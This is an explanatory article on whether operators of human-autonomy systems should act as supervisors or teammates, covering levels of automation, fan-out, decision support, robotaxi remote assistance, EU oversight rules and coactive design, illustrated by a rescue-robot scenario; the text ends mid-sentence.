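# Supervisor or Teammate: Choosing the Operator's Role and the Amount of Decision Support in Human-Autonomy Systems

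## What supervisors, teammates and decision support are

Human-autonomy systems combine people with machines or programs that can carry out part of a task without a person directing every step, such as drones that fly their own routes or the automatic controls of a power plant. The operator is the person who works with such a system and can affect what it does. As a supervisor, the operator sets the system's goals, watches it work and steps in when needed. As a teammate, the operator does part of the job and the system does another part, and the two adjust to each other as they work toward a shared goal. In both roles, the system gives the operator decision support, which is any information for making decisions, from raw sensor readings to a finished recommendation. Which role the operator should have and how much support the system should give are questions in human factors, the field that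 studies how people and equipment fit together.

The supervisor and teammate roles both differ from an older one, in which the operator drives the machine. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a large store fire on 13 May 2025, where the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade in the Netherlands used its firefighting robot for the first time. Firefighters steered the robot remotely, first to spray water from outside and then to enter parts of the building where hazardous substances kept people out. The brigade would like to stop steering, because it gets harder when visibility is poor and adds to the workload (the mental effort a task demands at a given time) of people who are already busy.

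Suppose a rescue coordinator arrives at a collapsed apartment block with four search robots. Each robot can find its own way over rubble and detect body heat and sound. The coordinator can't drive all four at once, so he or she has to choose between supervising them and working with them as a teammate.

### Supervisory control

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe supervisory control in terms of a control loop. A machine closes a control loop when it senses the state of things, acts on what it sensed, and senses the result. In supervisory control, the computer closes that loop by itself, while people set its starting conditions, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it. For example, a robot that meets a concrete slab steers round it without help from the coordinator who sent it to that floor. Sheridan and Hennessy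 compare the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff. They add that such a system can never be completely closed, since the supervisor has to be able to set new subgoals.

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer whose name is most closely tied to the idea, later split the supervisor's job into five functions. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, list them in the order in which they usually happen:

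1. **Plan.** Before the robots start, the coordinator divides the building into sectors and decides which ones matter most.
2. **Teach.** The coordinator enters the sectors and the rules, for instance that a robot should stop and report any heat source the size of a person.
3. **Monitor.** While the robots search, the coordinator watches the map and the incoming reports to see whether the search is going to plan.
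4. **Intervene.** One robot heads for a floor that an engineer has just declared unsafe, and the coordinator stops it.
5. **Learn.** Afterwards the coordinator notices that the robots kept reporting hot water pipes as people, and writes a better rule for next time.

The cycle can repeat many times within one job, and its functions trade off against each other. Chen and colleagues note that complex tasks need more planning and teaching, and that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on how well the supervisor planned and taught. For example, a coordinator who forgets to account for the hot pipes on Monday morning will spend that afternoon dismissing false alarms.

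### In, on and out of the loop

How directly the operator is involved in each decision is a separate matter, usually described as being in, on or out of the loop. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) defines these terms plainly.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. This suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a route, because the person needs time to review the proposal. With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while the person gets status updates and gives guidance. Hobbs and Li recommend this where a person would be too slow or where nobody needs to approve every step. With a human out of the loop, the system may get some guidance at the start and then observes and acts alone, which can make sense when regular communication is impossible.

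The coordinator may use all three in one afternoon. A robot waits for the coordinator's approval before it cuts through a wall (in the loop). It picks its own path along a corridor while the coordinator follows its position on a map (on the loop). Then it enters a basement with no radio signal and searches using the rules it already has (out of the loop).

(A terminology note: "out of the loop" in this sense is a design choice. The out-of-the-loop problem is something else, the loss of awareness and skill in people who watch automation instead of doing the task, and it can affect people who are officially on the loop.)

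### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers wanted a finer measure than three positions, and the best-known is a scale of ten levels. Sheridan and Verplank proposed an early version in 1978. The table follows Chen and colleagues' adaptation of a revision published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the operator makes every decision and takes every action |
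| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own program calls for that |
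| 10 | Makes all decisions and acts without regard to the operator |

A level measures how much the computer does but not which part of the work it does, so the 2000 revision distinguishes four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. The coordinator's robots gather heat readings by themselves. Software marks the readings that look like people, but the coordinator checks the doubtful ones. The software suggests the next sector, the coordinator picks one, and the robot drives there alone. No single level describes this system, and the ladder's wording (options, suggestions, vetoes) fits only the last two stages well.

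The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters is another example, from a real cockpit. It monitors the distance to the ground and waits longer than any pilot would before it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots. The automation is near the top of the ladder for that one manoeuvre, but the pilot is in charge for the rest of the flight. A level is meaningful only for a particular function, so "a level 7 system" is usually too vague to be useful.

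### Teaming and how it differs from delegation

Researchers have described computers as team players since the 1990s, but "team" could mean almost any contact between a person and a machine. *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020) is a review that other researchers cite as O'Neill and colleagues, after its co-author Thomas O'Neill. It proposed a narrower definition, in which a human-autonomy team has at least one person and at least one autonomous agent, a computer-based member with some freedom to act by itself. The members must share a goal and depend on each other in their actions and outcomes. The people must also recognise each member, including the agents, as having a distinct role.

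That gives two tests for a team. The first is interdependence, the degree to which what one party does depends on what the other does. The second is agency, meaning that people perceive the agent as acting with some independence and initiative. The review applies the second test by level of automation. The computer is a tool at levels 2 to 4, has partial autonomy at levels 5 and 6, and has high autonomy from level 7 upwards. It can be part of a team only from level 5.

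The agency test seems the shakier of the two, because it rests partly on the operator's attitude. The same robot could be a teammate to one coordinator and a piece of equipment to the next. A 2026 review, *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, finds that people tend to see AI as a subordinate when they work with it, which would disqualify a good many supposed teams. Interdependence is easier to check, since the designer of a task builds it in and an observer can see it. It also changes behaviour. In a 1996 experiment that the 2020 review describes as a landmark, people who worked interdependently with a computer rated its information as better and went along with it more. (Whether that is a good thing depends on whether the computer is right.)

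Interdependence comes in different strengths. Verhagen distinguishes four patterns, which the rescue site can illustrate:

- *Pooled.* Two robots search separate floors without any contact, and the coordinator adds up the results.
- *Sequential.* A robot checks a corridor for gas, and the coordinator's crew waits until it has finished.
- *Reciprocal.* Robot and coordinator take turns at the same job. The robot picks up a tapping sound, the coordinator recognises it as a person signalling, the robot moves closer to find where it comes from.
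- *Team.* Both work at the same moment, as when the robot holds up a panel while the coordinator reaches underneath.

Delegation needs only the first two. The coordinator tells the robot to search a sector, and the robot reports the result at the end, with no exchange in between. Teaming needs the last two, where each party keeps adjusting to what the other has just done. Suppose a neighbour tells the coordinator that the family in flat 3B sleeps at the back. The robot on that floor changes its route and finds the rear stairwell blocked. The coordinator then sends a crew to open it from the other side while the robot listens at the wall, a sequence that neither could have planned beforehand.

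Verhagen also distinguishes required interdependence, where one party cannot do the job alone, from opportunistic interdependence, where either party could, but they do it better together. Interdependence is required when a coordinator cannot enter the building and must rely on the robots, whether or not the arrangement is called teaming.

Other authors draw the boundaries differently. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a scoping review from 2023, describes terms for increasingly close contact (co-existence, cooperation, collaboration) and reserves "teaming" for the most interdependent collaboration that also involves social bonding. The social bonding condition would exclude nearly everything in this field. Chen and colleagues instead treat human-agent teaming as one way of looking at supervisory control. One test system in the 2020 review, RoboLeader, monitors a convoy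 of vehicles and proposes route changes, which it makes when the operator approves. The review counts this as teaming because it is level 5, but the operator could also fairly be described as a supervisor with a human-in-the-loop system. The names that studies give their conditions are therefore weak evidence of what the operators did.

The review found 76 empirical papers that met its definition. All of them reported on simulations, and 57 involved military or emergency tasks. The review also excluded physical robots because their physical presence might change how people react, so even the coordinator's robots would have been excluded.

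### Roles and what each needs to know

Two roles are enough for most purposes, but people at real sites can have other roles too. *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems* (Scholtz, 2002), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divided the people who deal with a robot into five roles. *Theory and Evaluation of Human Robot Interactions* (Scholtz, 2003) then worked out what information people and robots need in each kind of interaction.

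The supervisor monitors the robot and makes sure that any intervention goes to the right person. To do this, the supervisor needs enough information to notice when something requires intervention. For a self-driving vehicle with a remote supervisor, Scholtz sorted that information into fixed features of the surroundings (junctions, stop signs), moving or changing ones (traffic, pedestrians, lights), the vehicle's state, and the task's progress.

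Scholtz's operator works "inside" the robot, adjusting its control settings or taking over the steering. This is narrower than the usual sense of "operator", which also covers supervisors and teammates. The mechanic adjusts physical parts, such as a camera. Scholtz expected all three to have a specialised display.

A teammate works next to the robot and may have less equipment than a supervisor for following its behaviour. Teammates can give the robot commands that adapt the work to circumstances without changing the plan or mission. A bystander gives no commands and needs to know only enough about how the robot behaves to share the space safely.

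As a teammate in Scholtz's sense, the coordinator may tell a robot to go round a flooded room but may not call off the search of the east wing, so someone else must have that authority. Scholtz also allows several people to interact with one robot at the same time. A robot can therefore have a supervisor at a desk and a teammate beside it, who need different information.

### Situation awareness

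Situation awareness is what the operator needs to know at a given moment, and it has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is there, level 2 is understanding what it means for the goal, and level 3 is foreseeing what comes next. Scholtz illustrates them with driving. At level 1, the driver has noticed the cars on either side. At level 2, the driver understands what those cars are doing, such as changing lanes or slowing down. At level 3, the driver can judge from the turn signal of the car in front, or from how it has been driving, how likely it is to move into the far left lane.

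For the coordinator, level 1 might be seeing that robot 3 has stopped moving. Level 2 is realising that it stopped because the stairs are gone, and that nobody is now searching the third floor. Level 3 is predicting that the floor will still be unsearched at nightfall unless another robot goes there soon. Each level builds on the one before, so a failure at level 1 undermines the other two. Scholtz cites a finding that 76% of pilots' errors in situation awareness came from problems in perceiving the information they needed.

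Researchers usually measure this by freezing the simulation, blanking the screen and asking the operator questions about the present situation, aimed at each level. They then let the task continue.

A mental model is the operator's lasting understanding of how the system works and what it will do, including facts such as "these robots mistake hot pipes for people". People confuse it with situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of what is happening at the moment, for example in a particular stairwell. A coordinator with a good mental model learns more from the same display.

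### Two scales of decision support

Decision support varies in how much of the decision the system prepares and in how much the operator learns about the system, and the two are easy to confuse.

The first scale has four steps. At the lowest, the system gives the coordinator data, such as a map with heat readings. At the second, it offers options, such as three sectors worth searching. At the third, it makes a single recommendation, such as searching the boiler room. At the highest, it prepares an action that the coordinator can veto. For example, robot 2 will leave for the boiler room in 20 seconds unless the coordinator objects.

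*Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 experiment, illustrates this scale. Each participant monitored four agents that looked for targets, under four conditions in turn. In the manual condition, the agents detected objects and the participant decided whether each was friendly, neutral or enemy. In the advice condition, the agent suggested a type. In the consent condition, the agent marked the type and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the participant could review and change the agent's mark but didn't have to.

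In the "manual" condition, the operator only did the choosing manually, because the agents had already done the detecting. This is another example of the difference between levels and stages. The researchers place their veto condition at level 7, where the system acts first and informs the operator afterwards, but on the ladder a veto is level 6 and comes before the action. The order hardly matters for marks on a map, because the operator can change them back, but it would matter a great deal for a robot about to cut through a wall.

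The second scale also has four steps. At the first, the coordinator sees only the system's output. At the second, the display adds the system's status. For example, it may show that robot 2 is on the ground floor and heading for the boiler room, where the software rates the chance of a person being present at 70%. At the third, the display adds reasons, such as a heat source and a tapping sound from the same corner. At the fourth, the coordinator gets the whole decision rule, with the weight that heat, sound, distance and battery charge carry for every room in the building.

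Early expert systems came close to that top step. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee report on research needs for the US military, describes how the medical program MYCIN could print a trace of the rules it had followed. People found the traces helpful, but a complete chain of reasoning is often longer than people want to read. Deep learning systems have no comparable list of rules to print.

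The scales are independent. The coordinator could get one firm recommendation with no explanation, or a bare map of heat readings with a full account of how the sensors work and when they fail. So when a study finds that "more support" helps or harms, readers need to check which scale the researchers changed.

### Transparency and explanation

The second scale covers two kinds of information. Transparency means showing the system's current actions, planned actions and level of confidence. An explanation gives the reason for the system's advice or for something it has done or will do. "Robot 2 is going to the boiler room" is transparency, and "because of the tapping" is an explanation.

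Verhagen separates transparency from explanation by function, with transparency disclosing information and explanation clarifying it. The National Academies committee separates them mostly by time. Its "display transparency" gives the operator a real-time understanding of the system's actions, as part of situation awareness, while explainability provides the logic behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. The committee thinks that people under time pressure will decide mainly from the real-time display, and that explanations will mainly improve their mental models for later occasions. When there is more time, people can use both directly in the decision. On this view, the coordinator would use the map during the search and ask about the hot pipes afterwards. The time criterion isn't perfect, and the committee acknowledges that an explanation can come with a recommendation, or even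 before it, when the system's designers expect the question.

Many studies don't separate transparency from explanation. One definition that the committee quotes includes the system's "reasoning process" under transparency, and a widely used three-level model of transparency places reasoning at its second level. An experiment on "high transparency" may therefore have tested reasons, in which case its result belongs with the evidence on explanations. Conversely, Verhagen lists statements of confidence among the common types of explanation. By the definitions above, a robot's report of 70% confidence is transparency, because it shows how sure the system is without giving a reason. The safest way to tell which of the two a study tested is to check what its operators had on their screens.

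## The case for keeping the operator a supervisor

The most practical reason for keeping the operator a supervisor is that one supervisor can look after many machines. People who favour this role also think that treating the machine as a colleague misleads designers and makes it unclear who is accountable for what the machine does.

### How many machines one person can manage

The US Department of Defense has hoped for years to need fewer people per machine. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe its plan to have one supervisor manage several vehicles and missions, doing work that then took two or three people. They were wary of the plan because, even as the vehicles improved, supervisors would have the same attention and memory as the operators before them. Earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, including one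 with the Predator drone, had limited success.

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one operator can manage at once. Researchers who worked with ground robots proposed a simple formula for it based on neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance.

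If each of the rescue coordinator's robots can search alone for 180 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help, the coordinator has time to help six other robots while one searches.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 180 / 30 + 1 = 7

The "+ 1" is the robot that the coordinator is helping while the other six run by themselves. Seven is a best case because it assumes that each robot needs help exactly when the coordinator finishes with the previous one.

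Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles (in their case drones) spend waiting. A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time. If each of the coordinator's robots waits an average of 30 seconds before it gets help, the result is

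fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 180 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 4

So with half a minute of delay, the coordinator can supervise three fewer robots. The coordinator at the apartment block has exactly four, which leaves no spare capacity. The revised formula counts waiting as if it used up the operator's time. That's fair when the operator has failed to notice a problem, but harsh when robots are queueing, because the operator is then doing useful work on another robot.

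Cummings and Mitchell then measured the waits. Twelve people, most of them trainee or serving officers, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew their planned routes alone, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened, 7 times in a quiet half-hour session and 13 times in a busy one. Each operator had one of four kinds of decision support:

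- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a graphic timeline
- a timeline with recommendations for avoiding busy periods
- a timeline with software that armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Problems the operators hadn't noticed caused most of the waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for working out and entering solutions and 35 for queues. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the busy sessions into the formula, the predicted maximum number of drones fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. It fell by 36% even with the most automated version, which left operators the least to do.

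The operators who received recommendations kept adjusting the schedule in spare moments to remove busy periods that the software had predicted, and they lost track of what the drones were doing at the time. Only three people used each kind of support, so the ranking of the four kinds is weak evidence. The share of waiting due to unnoticed problems (63% in the quiet sessions and 72% in the busy ones) is slightly stronger evidence because it draws on all 12 people.

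The waits make it harder for one person to control dozens of drones, but the basic formula still favours a supervisor over a teammate. A teammate continually exchanges information with the robot, which shortens neglect time and lengthens interaction time. If the coordinator and a robot exchange information for 30 seconds after every 30 seconds of separate work, fan-out is 30 / 30 + 1 = 2 even without any waiting, so a coordinator with four robots could run only two of them.

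One limit of this argument is that the formula assumes identical vehicles that work independently. Robots searching connected parts of one building aren't independent, since a stairwell that blocks one robot changes the best route for another. Cummings and Mitchell also present their version of the formula as an upper limit on how many vehicles a person could control, not a prediction. And when a person works with only one robot, as a firefighter might with a firefighting robot, capacity gives no reason to prefer either role.

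### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are the largest civilian case of a few people looking after many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars as of 17 February 2026, or about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is somewhat high because some cars are always charging or parked. Counting rides instead of cars avoids this problem. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time, so each agent-hour covers about 34 rides.

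The fleet has grown since. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, put it at around 4,000 to 4,500 vehicles in October, so the February ratio may be out of date. In China, Pony.ai has gone from 20 to 30 vehicles per remote safety officer, according to *特斯拉，是Robotaxi的救星吗？* (Huxiu, 2026). Ratios can also reflect politics, as when Chinese regulators required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs. They kept that rule for a long time but have since loosened it, according to the website Human Progress.

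If all 43 cars were on the road and each request took an agent 30 seconds, the fan-out formula would give a neglect time of 42 × 30 seconds, or 21 minutes. The real neglect time is longer if the agents have spare time, and shorter if many of the cars are parked. People outside the companies can only guess. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, records that he asked seven of the companies how often their remote staff help the vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose it. Waymo also withheld its official ratio of staff to vehicles as confidential.

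The companies did explain how the work is organised. Waymo's letter to Markey describes agents who wait in a common pool. When the driving software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to an available agent, who supplies information or suggests a path, usually within seconds. The software can reject the suggestion, and it has usually resolved the ambiguity before the agent answers. The agent then returns to the pool and may help a different car next.

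This removes most of the delays that Cummings and Mitchell found. The car's software alerts an agent when the car needs help, so the agent doesn't have to notice. Queues also matter less. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires a truck to stay safe if nobody answers its request, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take robotaxis out of service when there are too many requests.

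But these agents do only part of a supervisor's job. Of Sheridan's five functions, they do a little teaching and intervene when the software requests help. Waymo says explicitly that they don't passively monitor the cars to see whether they should step in. The company gets its high ratio by relying on the software to detect problems, and when the software doesn't detect a mistake, it sends no request. Robotaxis therefore show that one person can respond to requests from dozens of vehicles, which is much easier than fully supervising them.

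Practice also varies between companies. As a last resort, Tesla's remote operators can drive a car directly at up to 10 miles per hour, which temporarily makes them drivers. Fleets also need workers besides remote agents. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, lists field response, maintenance, cleaning and customer support. She reports a model in which robotaxis cut frontline taxi jobs by 57% to 76%, far less than one would expect from a ratio of 43 cars to one agent.

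### Why "teammate" may be the wrong picture for designers

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the teammate idea even when there is no shortage of people. In his view, designers who think of a machine as a teammate try to make it resemble a person, and so neglect the advantages computers have over people. In *Human-Centered AI*, a talk for a US Air Force workshop on human-AI teaming, Shneiderman (2021) lists these advantages as sophisticated algorithms, huge databases, superhuman sensors, information-rich displays, and powerful effectors (the parts of a machine that act on the world).

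A designer who thinks of the coordinator's robot as a fellow searcher might give it a voice and a conversational manner. A designer who thinks of it as an instrument might instead show the heat readings from all four robots on one map, with changes from the last hour in colour. No human colleague could provide that map, and the coordinator would probably find it more useful than conversation.

Shneiderman prefers other models. One is the "supertool", such as a digital camera or a navigation app. Another is the "tele-bot", a machine that a person operates remotely, such as a Mars rover or the da Vinci surgical system. Da Vinci's makers insist that the surgeon, not the robot, performs the surgery. A third is the control centre, as in a hospital, where people oversee many processes at once.

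Shneiderman's other main claim is that high automation and high human control are compatible. The ten-level ladder of automation implies a trade-off between them, because on each higher rung the computer does more and the operator decides less. Shneiderman once thought in similar terms, and the 1986 edition of his textbook *Designing the User Interface* advised designers to balance automation against human control. The 2016 edition advised them to ensure human control while increasing automation, which makes sense only if the two are separate scales.

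A digital camera is highly automated but also gives the photographer a high degree of control, because the automation and the control apply to different parts of the job. The camera sets the focus and exposure faster than any photographer could, while the photographer points it, sees a preview, chooses the moment and can override the settings. A pacemaker is also highly automated, but it gives the patient almost no control from one heartbeat to the next.

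The point about two scales seems right, and it fits the earlier observation that a level of automation is meaningful only for a particular function. But it shows only that designers can combine automation with human control, not that automation leaves control intact. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the operators who received recommendations could still decide everything themselves, yet they lost track of their drones. A camera is also an easy case, because it stays in one person's hands and an out-of-focus picture does no serious harm.

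Rejecting the idea of the machine as a teammate also doesn't mean endorsing the operator as a supervisor. A surgeon using a da Vinci system controls the instruments directly, so the surgeon isn't a supervisor in Sheridan's sense. Of Shneiderman's models, only the control centre closely matches the supervisor's role. Defenders of teaming also reply to Shneiderman that a machine can be a teammate without resembling a person.

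Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, makes a related complaint about language. He points out that AI is a tool, and that nobody speaks of carpenter-hammer collaboration. His more unusual argument is that the word "collaboration" gives the machine credit for people's work. In his account, what looks like collaboration between a person and an AI is collaboration between people who never meet. Ordinary software involves programmers and users, but most AI systems also depend on data labellers, who mark up examples for the system to learn from, often for very low pay. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation which found that Kenyan workers on less than two dollars an hour had labelled data for ChatGPT's toxicity filters.

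Sarkar accepts that people who call AI a collaborator mean well, since they want to offer a better future than one where machines replace people. But he argues that AI doesn't behave like a human collaborator, partly because language models learn only from text and have no link to the physical world. He expected that to change, and it has begun to, as newer models also learn from images and sound.

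The labour argument is strongest for systems trained on large amounts of human data, and weak for a drone that follows rules written by its programmers. It's mainly about what to call the arrangement, since giving the team a more modest name wouldn't change how it divides the work. But it does apply to robotaxis. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and Markey's office says the public largely didn't know that such workers existed. A passenger would credit the car for getting round roadworks, even when a remote agent had helped.

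### Authority and responsibility

The third argument is that a person must be in charge of the machine and answerable for it. Shneiderman argues that only humans are legally and morally liable, and quotes the computer scientist Joanna Bryson: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents". A supervisor has the authority to stop the system, so there is at least a person to ask when something goes wrong. When a person and a machine share a decision as teammates, it may be harder to say whose decision it was.

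Regulators have taken up versions of this view. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) lists avoiding personification as a guiding principle. The agency wants the industry to treat AI as a tool and to keep responsibility with people. A pilot and an automatic system can still work closely together under this principle, but an accident report can't list the software as a crew member who made an error. A US Department of Defense directive that Shneiderman cites requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

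The European Union's AI Act is more detailed. Its Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems and requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee such a system must be able to

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much (the Act calls this automation bias)
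- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

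Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones this to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The role Article 14 describes is much like a supervisor's, especially in the parts about monitoring and stopping the system. But a teammate could have all of these powers too. If the coordinator works alongside a robot and can also halt it, the arrangement could satisfy the list. So the Act supports giving the operator a supervisor's authority, but it doesn't settle how the operator and the system should divide the work.

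The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves aircraft and road vehicles mostly to their own safety laws. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that helps run electricity, gas and water supplies, and software that dispatches emergency services or prioritizes calls. It would therefore affect control rooms and rescue coordinators sooner than drone pilots.

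### The moral crumple zone

The most serious objection to the argument from responsibility comes from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can protect the reputations of the technology and its makers in a similar way, because the blame for a failure falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over what happened.

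One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but it was easy to mistake for a sign that the valve was closed. The operators made the accident worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. Much of the early blame fell on them, as they were officially in control, although their instruments had misled them about the state of the reactor.

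A more recent case fits the idea less well because the operator was partly at fault. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. Uber's safety plan relied on the driver to notice rare failures, which people are bad at doing.

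Elish's argument shows that appointing a supervisor isn't enough, not that supervisors are a bad idea. A supervisor without real control can't prevent the failure and is mainly useful as someone to blame afterwards. Shneiderman's principle that only humans are liable doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't specify which human. The candidates include the designer, the company, the manager who set the number of vehicles per person, and the operator who happened to be on shift.

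In the most automated condition of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action before a drone armed or fired its weapons. Formally, a human authorised every shot, but an operator who was replanning one drone's route might miss the veto box for another, which would then fire. A military inquiry would find that the operator had the authority to stop the shot and did not use it.

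Robotaxis raise the same question in a milder form. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Yet the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The agent, who wasn't driving, had given a wrong answer that the car's software could have rejected but didn't. Asking why the software accepted the answer and what the agent could see on the screen would be harder than blaming and retraining the agent, but probably more useful.

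This is a particular problem for the supervisor's side because its first argument works against its third. The more vehicles one person supervises, the less that person can know about each. With seven robots and no waiting, the coordinator attends to each one for 30 seconds in every 210. If a robot brings down a weakened ceiling during the other 180 seconds, the coordinator is officially responsible for something he or she had no chance to see. An employer who wants a supervisor to be truly accountable may have to assign fewer vehicles than the formula allows.

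## The case for making the operator a teammate

Many hard jobs don't divide neatly between machine and person. At the collapsed apartment block, what a neighbour tells the coordinator can change a robot's search, and what the robot finds can change where the coordinator sends a crew. Advocates of the teammate role think this back-and-forth will happen whether or not designers plan for it. An operator who can only assign tasks and watch will be poorly equipped to handle it.

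### What a machine needs to be a team player

The best-known version of this view comes from Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They started from teams of people and listed four things that joint activity requires:

- *A Basic Compact.* The parties agree, often without saying so, to work together and to put shared goals ahead of their own short-term ones. Anyone who drops out has to tell the others. A robot with a failing battery must report it before abandoning its floor.
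- *Mutual predictability.* Each party can foresee what the others will do well enough to plan around it. The coordinator can send a crew up the east stairs only if robot 2 isn't about to block them.
- *Mutual directability.* Each party can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- *Common ground.* The parties share the knowledge and assumptions that matter for the job, and repair them when they come apart. If the coordinator thinks "east wing" includes the annexe and the robot's map leaves it out, nobody searches the annexe.

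Common ground takes effort even between people. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The technology gave the brigade commander no way to tell whether a staff member had noticed the event, so the commander called the staff member to check.

Automation is often much worse than a good human teammate at warning of trouble. If ice builds up on one wing, a good human copilot would mention that the plane was getting hard to hold level, but an autopilot can compensate without any sign to the crew until it nears the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared. Designers usually respond with an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues say such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

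They derived ten challenges for designers from the four requirements. A machine should be predictable and directable, and it should be able to enter into a compact, model its partners' intentions, show its own, interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help to direct attention, and limit the time and effort spent on coordination. Some of these conflict. For example, a machine that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, which can make the operator less willing to adapt in return. The last challenge also partly supports the case for making the operator a supervisor, since signals and checks take time, which is why a teammate has a lower fan-out than a supervisor.

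### Do better machines need less teamwork?

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, argue that teamwork matters more as machines improve. They point out that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training than their predecessors, and that the US Department of Defense's investments in autonomy raised its operating costs. Even very sophisticated systems rely on people to set goals, watch for anomalies and step in after failures. These tasks become harder when the machine is difficult to work with, however capable it is.

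Johnson and Vera also think accident statistics make people look worse than they are. Human error plays a part in over 80% of airline accidents, but this figure leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent. In a 2013 study they cite, commercial pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five.

Their example of self-driving cars holds up less well today. In 2017 the best company's cars needed a safety driver to prevent an accident about once every 50,000 miles, and Johnson and Vera concluded that good driving required the skills of both person and car. Waymo's cars now carry passengers without a driver, and remote agents only answer occasional requests. So better machines sometimes need less teamwork, at least when a company can spend years on one kind of task. Designers have less chance to do that for collapsed buildings, because each one is different.

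### Designing around interdependence

Klein and colleagues described a good partner but didn't explain how to build one. Two of them co-wrote *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which tries to do so. It criticizes supervisory control for starting by allocating each task to a person or a machine, when the most important tasks may be the ones they do jointly. Critics of levels of automation similarly object that the levels treat people and machines as interchangeable. The National Academies report includes that objection and a reply from the researchers David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who defend the levels as a systematic way to study how automation affects awareness and workload.

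Coactive design starts instead from the dependencies between the parties, both required and optional. Verhagen calls the optional ones opportunistic. Optional help includes progress reports ("I'm running late"), warnings ("watch your step") and news of unexpected events ("it has started to rain").

Johnson and colleagues suggest, from their own observations rather than measurement, that handling optional dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones. A designer who considers only what the robot can't do will give it a way to ask for help, but may omit optional support, such as a way for the coordinator to warn the robot after hearing a ceiling creak.

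To support either kind of dependency, the partners need three properties:

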